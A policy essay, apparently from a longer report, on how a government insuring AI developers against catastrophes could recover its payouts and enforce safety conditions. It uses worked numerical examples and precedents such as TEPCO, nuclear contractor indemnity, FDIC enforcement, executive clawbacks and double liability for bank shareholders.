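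The expected date of full repayment keeps getting later. In 2013 government auditors thought it could take up to 31 years to recover ¥5 trillion, according to The Japan Times' *Taxpayers take note* (2013). Taxpayers would cover an estimated ¥79.4 billion of interest in the meantime. By 2022 about ¥8 trillion was outstanding, and the auditors' worst case was full repayment in 2064. They blamed the delay on technical difficulties and TEPCO's worsening finances, according to the AP (2022). Those finances have not recovered, and the company lost ¥454.2 billion in the year to March 2026, mainly because of the cost of dismantling the plant, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026).

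Letting an AI developer repay slowly without interest gives it a large discount. If the developer repaid $35 billion in equal instalments over 40 years, and its investors expected a 10% return on their money, the debt would cost them the equivalent of only $8.6 billion paid at once.

TEPCO's owners still lost heavily, even though the state kept the company alive. The shares traded above ¥2,000 before the disaster and at ¥648 in April 2026. A loss like that would matter to an AI developer's investors. But the state also needs TEPCO to make money so that the company can repay it. A government owed billions by an AI developer would have a similar reason to let it keep releasing models.

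### Tracing the harm to a model

If the state pays victims and takes over their claims against the developer, it must still prove what the victims would have had to prove. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate people whom the car injures (*Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*). Anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, then becomes equally liable to the insurer (*Right of insurer etc to claim against person responsible for accident*). The victim can be paid without showing that the software was defective, but the insurer must show this to recover from the manufacturer.

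Self-driving cars are still too rare in Britain to show how often insurers will win. Insurers should get better as they study many similar crashes, but a state might have to investigate a single AI catastrophe with no earlier case to learn from and most of the evidence on the developer's servers.

It may also be unclear whose model was responsible. The agent that shut down the hospitals might have used one company's model to plan the attack and another's to write the code. Courts could divide liability by market share, as California's Supreme Court allowed in 1980 for people harmed by the drug DES who could not identify its maker. If five developers had equal market shares, each would owe the state $7 billion after the $50 billion disaster, and the careful ones would pay as much as the careless one.

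Even when the state knows which model was involved, the developer can blame the company that deployed it or the criminal who misused it, and Eastland found few precedents for dividing the blame. If a court assigned 60% of the fault to others and made each party pay only its own share, the developer would owe the state $14 billion instead of $35 billion after the $50 billion disaster.

U.S. oil spill law deals with part of this problem by making one company pay first. A company that blames someone else for a spill must still compensate the victims, but it then takes over the claims against that party. After Deepwater Horizon, the judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner and 3% to the contractor that had cemented the well. BP obtained $4 billion from Anadarko, a co-owner of the well. An AI developer could similarly pursue its customers, about whom it knows more than the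 state does, though it would rarely recover much from a criminal.

Open weights make recourse even harder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model privately, remove its safeguards or combine it with another. The developer has no record of what the model did and can argue that a later modification caused the harm. The developer may also be a foreign company with few assets the state can reach. If publishing the weights cut the state's chance of success from 30% to 5%, the example developer would expect to pay about $81 million a year less in recourse, so the rule would reward it for a release it cannot reverse.

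### Collecting from a company made of people and code

A court order against an oil company can reach wells and refineries, which keep their value under new owners. An AI developer may have fewer assets like these, since its staff could leave before the state wins its case and it may rent much of its computing from other companies. The state could seize the developer's model weights, but it might struggle to sell a model it had just proved was too dangerous to use.

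Suppose the $50 billion disaster drives customers away, and the developer, once worth $200 billion, sells for only $60 billion in bankruptcy. Lenders with a claim on its chips and buildings take the first $20 billion. The developer also owes the state $35 billion and ordinary creditors $45 billion, so the remaining $40 billion covers 50 cents on the dollar, and the state recovers $17.5 billion. US bankruptcy law would not normally put the state's claim ahead of those of other ordinary creditors. If the programme had a cap and the state had paid only part of the victims' losses, the state might have to wait for its money until the victims had received the rest of theirs.

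### Ways to make recourse more reliable

It would be easier for the state to prove its case if the developer had to record which version of a model took each important action, who was using it, and what the company's tests had found before release. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A state should not make injured people wait for such a report, but it could require the developer to produce one. Logs would do little for models that other people run on their own computers. They would also create evidence against the developer, which could discourage it from testing, so the law would have to require particular tests as well as the preservation of their results.

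Lawmakers could also reverse the burden of proof, requiring the developer to show that it took proper care. Suppose this raised the state's success rate to 60% against a careless developer and 20% against a careful one. Adopting the $150 million safety measure would then save the developer about $156 million a year, just enough to justify it. A careful developer would still expect to pay $46.5 million a year in recourse, so the rule would add some cost to scaling. The European Union's revised product liability law, which covers software sold after December 9, 2026, shifts part of the burden by letting courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

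Narrower triggers would also simplify the state's case. If the policy allows it, Britain's law on self-driving cars lets an insurer recover from a policyholder who failed to install a software update that he knew was critical to safety. An AI programme could list failures that are easy to check, such as leaving a stolen account active after a warning. But a developer could avoid everything on the list and still be careless in ways that nobody had foreseen.

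None of this helps if the developer cannot pay. A lien, a legal claim on the developer's assets, could put the state ahead of ordinary creditors. In the bankruptcy example, the state would recover its full $35 billion, leaving ordinary creditors $5 billion instead of $22.5 billion. Shareholders would lose everything in either case, so the lien would affect creditors more. If recourse were certain to succeed, the extra loss to ordinary creditors would average $70 million a year, or about 0.16% of what the developer owed them. They might ask more questions about safety before lending, but such a small rise in borrowing costs would hardly discourage a company from building its next data centre.

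A lien that also outranked lenders with collateral would be a stronger measure, because those lenders help pay for the chips. Some US states, including New Jersey, have such a lien on polluted land after they pay to clean it up. A similar lien on AI developers' assets could make it more expensive for them to borrow to expand, even if they are careful.

Warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, avoid most of the legal process. The developer could give the state warrants when it joined the programme, and the state could use them only if it had to pay for a disaster caused by that developer's model. Suppose the warrants let the state buy 10% of the company for almost nothing. After either large disaster, the state would receive shares worth $18.5 billion if the company kept its remaining value. The owners' expected loss would be $92.5 million a year, nearly as much as under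 recourse with a 30% success rate, and the state would not have to prove fault. The state would also share in the value of the staff and code, as long as they stayed with the company.

A fixed 10% stake would reward the developer for making disasters less likely, but not for stopping one from growing. The state could instead take 1% of the company for each $5 billion it paid. It would then own 7% after the $50 billion disaster and the whole company once it had paid $500 billion. The shares would be worth little if customers and staff had left. If they had stayed, the state would own part of a company whose value depended on selling more AI, while also deciding whether that company could safely train another model.

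## Would the state really withdraw cover from a developer that broke the rules?

A backstop could require the developer to run certain tests before releasing a model, protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents. Under a forfeiture rule, a developer that broke one of these requirements would lose its right to be indemnified. The state would have less to prove than in a negligence case, but it would have to enforce the rule against a company that the economy or the armed forces might depend on.

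### What withdrawing cover could mean

A government could cancel the developer's cover for future disasters. If the developer kept operating without cover, the public would carry the risk, and in the running example victims would go uncompensated for an average of $800 million of harm a year. If the law let only covered developers operate, cancellation would shut the company down. A milder option is to keep covering the models already in use but refuse to cover new ones. Where cover was compulsory, that would stop the developer from scaling but would not switch off services that hospitals and banks were using.

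After a disaster, a government could also refuse to indemnify the developer, or it could pay the victims and then charge the developer. The table compares these choices after a trillion-dollar disaster, for the $200 billion developer with a $15 billion retention.

| What the state does | Developer pays | State pays | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cover in place | $15 billion | $985 billion | nothing |
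| Refuses to indemnify the developer | $200 billion | nothing | $800 billion |
| Pays victims and charges the developer | $200 billion | $800 billion | nothing |

The developer loses everything whether the state refuses to pay or charges it afterwards, so refusing adds no deterrence. It only moves $800 billion of losses from the state to the victims, who had no part in the violation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists refusing claims after gross negligence among insurers' tools against moral hazard. That makes sense for fire insurance on a factory, where the company that broke the terms also loses the payout. A programme that exists to compensate the public would have to pay the victims and then charge the developer, which is the same as recourse for negligence except that a broken condition triggers it.

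### Why the threat may not be believable

If the state always charged a developer that had broken the rules, the developer's expected payment would rise from $95 million a year to $420 million, which is a strong incentive to comply. If the conditions required the safety measure that halves the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, adopting it would save the developer $332.5 million a year, so the developer would pay $300 million for it. With no backstop, it would pay at most $100 million. Forfeiture gives the stronger incentive because obeying the rule protects the developer from almost the whole cost of both large disasters.

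If the developer expects the state to follow through only 10% of the time, the extra $325 million shrinks to $32.5 million, and the measure is worth $40 million a year to it. The developer would buy the measure at $300 million only if it expected the state to follow through at least 90% of the time.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why a sensible government may fail to carry out a sensible threat. In one of their examples, society would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there and the army engineers then build the levees.

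In Kydland and Prescott's general argument, people act in a first period partly on what they expect the government to do in a second. The best plan for the second period therefore takes account of its effect on first-period behaviour. But a government that chooses afresh in the second period treats that behaviour as fixed, because nothing can change it. The two approaches give the same policy only if expectations did not affect what people did, or if what they did made no difference to society. Kydland and Prescott add that "it is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", since each decision is the best one available at the time.

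The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the developer skips the required measure and then causes the $50 billion disaster. The state pays victims $35 billion and could charge the developer for it. But customers have already left, and officials expect the bill would bankrupt the company and do another $60 billion of damage to the businesses that rely on it. Forgiving the debt is the better choice at that point, because collecting it would come too late to make the developer take the precaution. A developer that foresees this will skip the measure and save $300 million a year, while society loses a safety benefit with an expected value of $500 million a year.

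Governments do keep some promises of this kind, such as patents, which are Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let anyone make it. Governments rarely do so, because they want people to keep inventing. But thousands of inventors would notice a broken promise at once, while an AI programme might have five developers and no catastrophe for decades. Officials dealing with the first catastrophe would have little reason to protect the programme's reputation for enforcing its rules.

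A government can also act against a developer it values. The Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as CSIS notes. But it could lift those controls later, and they did not threaten to bankrupt the company during a national emergency.

### Nuclear contractors: fines in place of forfeiture

Private contractors run the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, and the department indemnifies them for nuclear accidents. Before Congress renewed the arrangement in 1988, lawmakers considered withdrawing the indemnity from contractors whose gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused an accident. The department's *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* describes two concerns, that contractors might refuse the work and that victims might not receive prompt compensation. Congress kept the indemnity and let the department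 fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for each safety violation.

The same law raised the indemnity from $500 million to $9.43 billion. It also required the department to indemnify every contractor whose work involved a nuclear risk, so the department could no longer hire a contractor for such work without covering it. The indemnity still applies after gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023).

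The department's fines were small, averaging about $71,000. By January 1999 it had imposed 28 of them, worth $1,995,000 in total. It had spent $78 million on one settlement with people living or working near its uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, who had accused the contractor of wilful misconduct, among other things.

Congress also exempted seven contractors by name, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy defended the exemptions, arguing that universities would not risk their endowments and that the department might have to pay them higher fees to cover possible fines. Fines do little to deter a contractor that recovers them through higher fees.

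Congress tightened the rules in 2005 by ending the exemptions, though it capped a non-profit contractor's fines at one year's fees. The Department of Energy still uses its powers. According to Holman and Miller, who direct two of its enforcement offices, it closed 15 cases in the 2024 financial year, eight of them with preliminary notices of violation. In December 2025, the department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Lawrence Livermore National Security* (2025) announced an investigation into how two workers at Livermore had entered a high-radiation area without permission. A final notice can come years after the failures. The department's *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026) concerns safety failures between 2019 and 2022.

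The department argues that indemnified contractors are more motivated to work safely, because safety rules and fines come with the indemnity. The department has an interest in that conclusion, since it says it could not do its work without the contractors. It can also cut a contractor's fee, stop the work or end the contract. A government that backed a private AI developer would have these powers only over work it bought from the developer.

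The history is a discouraging precedent for using forfeiture against AI developers. Congress was deciding in advance, when a threat to withdraw cover is easiest to make, and it still concluded that it needed the contractors too much to make that threat.

### Banks: a power that regulators almost never use

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, can end a bank's insurance if the bank operates unsafely or breaks the law. Few banks could survive that. From 2010 to 2012, as the industry recovered from the financial crisis, the FDIC began 1,865 enforcement and related actions but ended no bank's insurance against the bank's will. The FDIC's *Annual Report 2024* shows another 375 actions from 2022 to 2024, again with no involuntary terminations. According to an FDIC manual, the agency generally ends a bank's insurance only after other remedies have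 failed.

These figures show that the FDIC relies on other tools, but they do not prove that banks ignore the threat of losing cover, since a threat can work without being carried out. Between 2010 and 2012 the FDIC obtained 675 consent orders that required banks to change their practices and 319 that removed individual directors or officers or barred them from banking.

The FDIC also avoids punishing customers for the bank's conduct. If it did end a bank's insurance, existing deposits would stay insured for six months to two years. When a bank fails, the FDIC pays insured depositors even if the managers broke the rules, and the shareholders usually lose their money.

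Regulators can be this hard on shareholders because they can often sell a failed bank to a healthy one over a weekend, and customers keep using their accounts. They closed 157 banks in 2010. But in 2008 the government rescued Citigroup, which was too large to handle this way. A leading AI developer would probably resemble Citigroup more than a small local bank. A programme could make the threat of forfeiture more believable by arranging in advance for another operator to take over the models, along with the computing contracts and staff needed to run them.

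### Exceptions for misconduct

Several US laws take away a company's protection only for something close to deliberate wrongdoing. The PREP Act of 2005 shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products from most lawsuits, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company meant to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification and disregarded an obvious danger. If federal drug regulators oversee the conduct, the manufacturer generally keeps its protection unless the government has already taken successful enforcement action against it. In such cases, victims depend on enforcement by a government that may have wanted the product released quickly.

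The space-launch law bars the government from paying any part of a claim that results from the launch company's wilful misconduct. The company still owes the money, but people harmed by falling debris would lose the public layer of cover when the company had behaved worst.

Public Law 85-804, which lets agencies indemnify contractors for unusually dangerous defence work, can protect victims better. Under the standard contract clause, a contractor whose senior officials act wilfully or in bad faith loses cover for damage to its own property and for most claims by the government, but keeps cover for claims by injured outsiders. The Department of Energy quotes this clause, though it describes its indemnity as having a wider exclusion, for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. An AI programme could copy the clause and withdraw only the benefits that belong to the developer.

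The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits liability for approved anti-terrorism products. A seller with the highest level of approval gains a legal presumption that protects it from many claims, but loses it if the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in the information it gave to the government. This rule punishes sellers for lying to the reviewers but does little about a seller that tells the truth and is careless later.

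The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would go further. A state-licensed organisation would verify that an AI model met an acceptable standard for a particular risk. If the model then caused harm of that kind, courts would presume that the developer was not liable. An injured person could defeat the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had done one of the following and had thereby caused the injury:

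- acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly;
- obtained the verification through misleading statements or omissions;
- failed to do what it had told the verifier it would do;
- failed to meet a condition of the verification;
- failed to disclose new risks or known weaknesses in its safeguards;
- failed to make corrections that the verifier had ordered.

The bill was still in committee in early August 2026, according to CSIS. Its list would include far more than deliberate wrongdoing, although the standard of proof is higher than in most civil cases.

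Ohio's threat is also more believable than forfeiture of an indemnity, because the presumption is a liability shield. Withdrawing an indemnity saves the state money but may leave victims unpaid. Victims have a better chance of compensation if the developer loses a shield, so they have a strong reason to seek this, and a judge can decide the matter without a minister having to act. But removing a shield only changes what the developer owes, so it would not provide the $800 billion that the developer lacks.

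### Penalties that a government is more likely to impose

A government can make its threats more believable by penalizing violations before any disaster occurs. At that point the developer is financially healthy, nobody is waiting for compensation, and officials can choose a penalty that the company will survive.

The table gives several penalties for skipping the required safety measure. It assumes that the state would charge the developer after one disaster in ten, but that inspectors would find and penalise the violation in half of all years.

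| Penalty for the violation | Chance that the state imposes it | Added to the developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all cover after a disaster | 10% | $32.5 million |
| 10% coinsurance above the retention | 50% | $56 million |
| Retention rises from $15 billion to $50 billion | 50% | $87.5 million |
| Fine of $1 million a day for a year | 50% | $182.5 million |
| Loss of $1 billion in collateral | 50% | $500 million |

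The modest penalties work better than total forfeiture, and the last of them would persuade the developer to adopt the $300 million measure. The state can take a fine or collateral in any year when inspectors find a violation, but it can refuse cover only after a disaster.

**Automatic increases.** A statute could raise the developer's retention or coinsurance share as soon as an inspector confirmed a violation. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set different responses in advance for different circumstances, so a binding rule need not be crude. US banking regulators have worked under such rules since 1991. They must restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls, and must usually close it within 90 days of its capital reaching 2% of its assets. The rules did not prevent heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2007, partly because banks' reported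 capital fell too late. An AI trigger would have the same weakness if inspectors confirmed violations only after something had gone wrong. The state would still have to collect the larger retention after a disaster, when it would again be tempted to forgive the debt.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees commercial reactors, routinely penalises companies, but its fines are small. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* counts 73 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2024, including 14 notices proposing fines that totalled $188,000. The NRC took 71 such actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Fines averaging about $13,000 cannot matter much to a power company's budget, though they draw attention to its failures and can lead to harsher measures.

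AI fines would need to be much larger. CSIS reports that a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, more than the $300 million safety measure. The developer would still skip the measure if it expected inspectors to miss the violation half the time, as in the table, or to settle for much less than the maximum.

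Officials who need a developer's models for defence have a reason not to punish it. The Department of Energy keeps its nuclear safety enforcers separate from the offices that manage its programmes, and describes them as a counterweight to pressure over schedules and budgets. An AI programme could give decisions about penalties to a separate commission whose members served fixed terms. That would help with ordinary penalties, but after a catastrophe Congress could pass a law overruling the commission, and would be most likely to do so when the penalty threatened the developer's survival.

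Lawmakers could also give a developer's rivals a stake in enforcement by using penalty money to reduce what they owe to the industry pool. The rivals would then lose money if the state waived a penalty, so they would lobby against waivers. They would also have a motive to exaggerate a competitor's violations, so they should not decide whether a penalty applies.

If the developer has already deposited $1 billion as collateral with an independent trustee, the state does not have to collect anything. Officials who want to be lenient must publicly hand money back to a company that broke the rules, which is harder than quietly failing to send a bill. On the earlier assumptions about investors' returns, the deposit would cost an honest developer $60 million a year. The developer would find the $300 million measure worth buying if it thought its chance of losing the deposit was at least about 30%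 a year.

None of these penalties does much to slow a developer that obeys the rules. They would restrain scaling only if the conditions of cover limited it, for example by requiring the developer to prove that its safeguards worked before training a larger model. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a law against building on the plain would make the threat to withhold levees unnecessary.

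### What counts as a violation?

The simplest condition would be that a developer must follow its own published safety framework. The company understands its own rules, and an inspector can compare them with what it did. But the company also writes those rules, and it could protect its cover by promising little, since a developer that made detailed commitments would risk its cover whenever it missed one. Ohio's bill partly solves this by requiring verifiers to enforce their own standards as well as the developer's policies. A programme could also require the state's approval before a developer weakened its framework.

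Conditions in a statute, like the federal safety rules that oil companies must follow to keep their liability limit, would apply to everyone and be harder to weaken. But Congress writes laws slowly, and a test that suited one year's models might be useless for the next year's. Vague wording such as "reasonable safeguards" would last longer, but it would reopen the arguments about negligence that forfeiture was meant to avoid.

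Licensed verifiers could update the requirements more quickly. Under the House draft, large frontier developers would have to hire one every six months, and the verifier would report any failure or serious weakness to the government. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. CSIS replies that AI verifiers would need a public licence, and that state proposals bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a verifier that could lose a large client by being strict would still have a reason to be lenient. The state could remove that reason by assigning the verifiers.

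Ohio's bill tries to discipline verifiers by requiring the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved causes a serious harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. But the next section lets the attorney general give the verifier a chance to fix the problem first, if the public interest requires it. With only a few verifiers in the market, revoking one licence could disrupt many AI companies at once, so the public interest might nearly always seem to require giving that chance. The threat of revocation would also give a verifier a strong reason to deny that the model had caused the harm.

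The programme must also decide whether to withdraw cover only when the violation caused the disaster. If causation isn't required, a developer could lose all its cover for filing a form late, and officials would be unwilling to enforce that rule. Requiring causation gives the state the same problems of proof it faces in recourse. Small fixed fines avoid this difficulty because the state can impose them for the violation alone.

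### The reward for keeping quiet

Forfeiture can make a developer hide the information that would prevent a disaster. Suppose an engineer discovers that the company skipped a required test. If the company reports this and loses its cover, its expected cost rises by $325 million a year. If it says nothing, it pays only if a disaster happens and investigators discover the skipped test. If they have a 50% chance of discovering it, the expected cost rises by only $162.5 million a year, even if the state always withdraws cover when it learns of a violation.

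The usual remedy is to treat a violation differently from its concealment. The Energy Department's enforcement programme gives contractors incentives to find, report and correct their own safety problems. The NRC also uses enforcement to encourage companies to identify their own violations, according to Morgan Lewis. Ohio's bill takes a similar approach. A developer can lose its presumption for failing to disclose a newly discovered risk, but need not lose it if it discloses the risk and makes the required corrections. As with recourse, the law would also have to require particular tests so that developers could not avoid learning about risks.

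Suppose a developer that reported the skipped test kept its cover and paid $20 million for repairs and a fine, while one that concealed it would forfeit everything. Reporting would be much cheaper than silence, which has an expected cost of $162.5 million. But if the developer thought the state would enforce the forfeiture only one time in ten, the expected cost of silence would fall to $16.25 million, less than the cost of reporting. Leniency for developers that report therefore works only if they believe the state would punish concealment. Protecting whistleblowers and inspecting records every year would help the state catch concealment before a disaster, when it is more willing to punish it.

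## Should executives and shareholders pay when the state does?

Fines, retentions and recourse impose losses on the developer as a company. They change its decisions only if the people who make or influence those decisions also expect to lose something, and several things protect them from such losses.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Many also diversify, so a pension fund with 0.2% of its assets in the developer would lose little if it went bankrupt. Executives depend more on a single company, since they could lose their jobs and reputations after a disaster. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a large body of research in which managers resist safety spending that conflicts with profits. Managers usually hold a post for only a few years, which is too short for the benefit of preventing a very rare accident to show up in their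 results.

Executives can also take money out before a disaster. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, and two colleagues calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both investment banks collapsed. Those executives lost large sums on the shares they still held, but they kept the money from the shares they had already sold.

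Lawsuits against individual executives and directors rarely make them pay with their own money. Companies normally buy insurance that covers their directors' legal costs and damages. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, also lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages to it or its shareholders for mere carelessness.

### Clawback rules

A clawback recovers or cancels pay that a company has already awarded. The main US rules grew out of accounting scandals and the 2008 financial crisis, and British regulators wrote theirs for banks.

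| Rule | Who pays | Trigger | Pay at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 304 (2002) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The company restates its accounts because of misconduct | Bonuses, share awards and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the false accounts |
| SEC Rule 10D-1 (2022) | Executive officers of listed companies | The company restates its accounts to correct a material error, whoever is to blame | Excess incentive pay from the previous three financial years |
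| Dodd-Frank Act liquidation authority (2010) | Directors and senior executives substantially responsible for a large financial company's failure | The government winds up the company under this law | All pay from the previous two years, or from any year after fraud |
| British banking rules | Senior managers and other staff who take significant risks | Misbehaviour, material error or a serious failure of risk management | Bonuses for at least seven years after the award, or up to ten for senior managers during an investigation |

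The first two rules would do nothing after most AI disasters, because a developer can cause a catastrophe and still publish accurate accounts. Rule 10D-1 also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it leaves out shares that employees earn simply by staying at the company, which are a large part of pay at technology startups. But its ban on companies insuring their executives against the clawback or repaying them afterwards is worth copying.

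British regulators chose the clawback trigger that best fits AI, a serious failure of risk management. They also make banks defer at least 40% of large bonuses, and 60% of the largest. A bank can then cancel a bonus it hasn't yet paid, which is much easier than suing a former employee who has already paid tax on the money and spent it. In October 2025 the regulators roughly halved the deferral period for the most senior bankers, to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, since developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

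Companies and regulators have occasionally recovered large sums from executives. In 2007 William McGuire, the former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to return about $448 million after an investigation into backdated stock options, in a case brought partly under section 304. Wells Fargo's board cancelled, cut or recovered more than $180 million of executive pay, including about $69 million from the chief executive, John Stumpf, after employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. The board acted under the bank's own policies and heavy pressure from Congress, and much of the money was in awards it had not yet paid out.

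The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic in 2023 exposed a gap in the Dodd-Frank rule. The FDIC could not use the clawback because it handled the failures under ordinary banking law, and the government has never used the Dodd-Frank liquidation authority. At the first two banks, the government protected every depositor, including those above the insurance limit, while shareholders lost their investments. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had sold $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks before his bank failed, under a plan he had arranged in January. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to extend clawbacks to such cases, but that Congress ended without passing it. The FDIC had to go to court instead, suing 17 of Silicon Valley Bank's former executives and directors in January 2025.

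Congress did not close the gap, despite good reasons and wide support for doing so. An AI programme would do better to write the clawback into the original terms, while the developer is still seeking cover from the state.

### Why a disaster is a poor trigger

Suppose a manager at the example developer earns a $40 million bonus for releasing a model on schedule, and must repay it if the trillion-dollar disaster happens within seven years. Skipping the safety measure from the earlier sections raises the chance of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 0.35 points over the seven years. Skipping it therefore adds about $140,000 to her expected repayment, so she still gains on average if it raises her bonus by $200,000.

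A longer clawback period hardly helps, because the disaster is so unlikely in any year. But if she loses the bonus whenever an inspector finds that her team skipped a required measure, and inspectors find half of such violations, her expected loss from skipping one is $20 million. Like penalties on the company, a clawback deters much more strongly when a violation triggers it than when a catastrophe does.

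Making executives pay for the disaster itself does not solve the problem, because a bill of $50 billion or more would far exceed what most of them own. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) predicts that managers facing such a bill would either spend too much on safety or, more likely, resign. Those who stayed might be people with little to lose, willing to run a very dangerous company for a very high salary.

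### The case for charging shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman would charge the shareholders instead. When a company harms outsiders and cannot pay them in full, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to her stake, a rule they call pro rata liability. If a hotel fire left $200 million of damages unpaid, an investor with 5% of the hotel company would owe $10 million. Under the rule that normally applies to business partners, victims could demand the whole $200 million from her if the other owners had no money.

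A pro rata rule avoids many of the usual objections to shareholder liability. If each shareholder could owe the entire shortfall, investors would have to track one another's wealth, and rich people would avoid owning shares. Under a pro rata rule, an investor's risk depends only on the size of her own holding.

Her loss would also be manageable if she had spread her money across many companies. Hansmann and Kraakman's worst case is a judgment worth five times the value of the company, the same ratio as in the running example's trillion-dollar disaster. A small investor with $5,000 of her $100,000 portfolio in that company would lose $25,000, including the value of her shares. An institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 1% of them.

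The rule needs a date to determine which shareholders owe the money. If only those who held shares at the final judgment were liable, everyone with assets would sell before then. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable those who own shares when victims file their claims or when managers learn that claims are very likely, whichever comes first. Later buyers would owe nothing for that disaster, so trading could continue. For a runaway AI agent, the date would be close to when the company understood what was happening.

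Hansmann and Kraakman argue that if small shareholders should be spared because they have no say in how the company behaves, the company should be spared too, since its shareholders bear the cost when it pays. They expect that investors who had to pay for the worst disasters would demand more information about safety, and that a dangerous project would lower the share price and therefore the executives' own wealth. Even if managers ignored the share price, fewer investors would put money into companies whose dangers outweighed their benefits.

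Their article also shows that limited liability can make a company too large when its activity carries a small chance of damage far above the company's value, and that chance rises faster than production. They suggest the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India, as an example. Limited liability could therefore encourage a frontier developer to scale too far if each larger model raised the risk of catastrophe faster than it raised the company's output.

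### Double liability at American banks

American bank shareholders were subject to a limited version of this rule for about 70 years. Under an 1864 law, the owners of a failed national bank lost their investment and could owe up to the same amount again. Most states had similar rules for the banks they chartered. California went further and held the shareholders of ordinary companies liable without limit, in proportion to their stakes, until 1931.

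The receivers who wound up failed national banks for the government collected $95 million of the $181 million charged to shareholders, or 52%, according to *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021). That money made up 16% of all payments to depositors and other ordinary creditors. The share collected ranged from 16% in the District of Columbia to 85% in Delaware. An earlier history by Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (1992) put federal recoveries at $68.4 million through 1934, or 28% of creditors' losses.

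Double liability may have done more good before banks failed than after. Of the 14,394 national banks the government chartered, 5,907 closed voluntarily. Macey and Miller, among others, infer that owners who saw trouble coming shut their banks while there was still enough money to repay depositors. Some of those banks must have closed for unrelated reasons, but owners who were also managers had the knowledge and the motive to close early. An AI developer's owners may get less warning, because a bank usually weakens over months while a model could cause a disaster in its first week.

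*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared banks in states with and without double liability before the Great Depression. It concluded that the rule reduced risk-taking but could not guarantee that banks stayed stable when the whole economy was in trouble.

In *Shareholder liability and bank failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size during the Depression, in neighbouring states with different shareholder liability rules. Banks whose shareholders had limited liability got into distress at a rate 29% higher than the others. The result held when they checked for other differences between the states using national banks, which followed the same rules everywhere.

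The strongest evidence about executives comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021). In 19th-century New England, a banker's creditors could generally take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws then protected wives' property, but only in later marriages, so two bankers in the same region could have different amounts at stake depending on when they had married. Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

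By contrast, *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (2018), which compared state and national banks in New York and New Jersey, found no evidence that double liability reduced risk before the Depression. It did find that depositors at banks with double liability were less likely to run. Its explanation is that the shareholders' guarantee made depositors feel safer, so they paid less attention to the bank's conduct. Macey and Miller also observed that banks with double liability borrowed more relative to their capital, as one would expect if depositors treated the guarantee as extra capital.

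These findings may be compatible. If double liability calmed depositors, it could have reduced distress in the 1930s without making loans safer, which would explain part of the 29% difference. Calmer depositors would not explain why the New England bankers made more fraudulent loans when they had less to lose. The loss of depositor discipline matters less for AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders who could not have monitored the developer.

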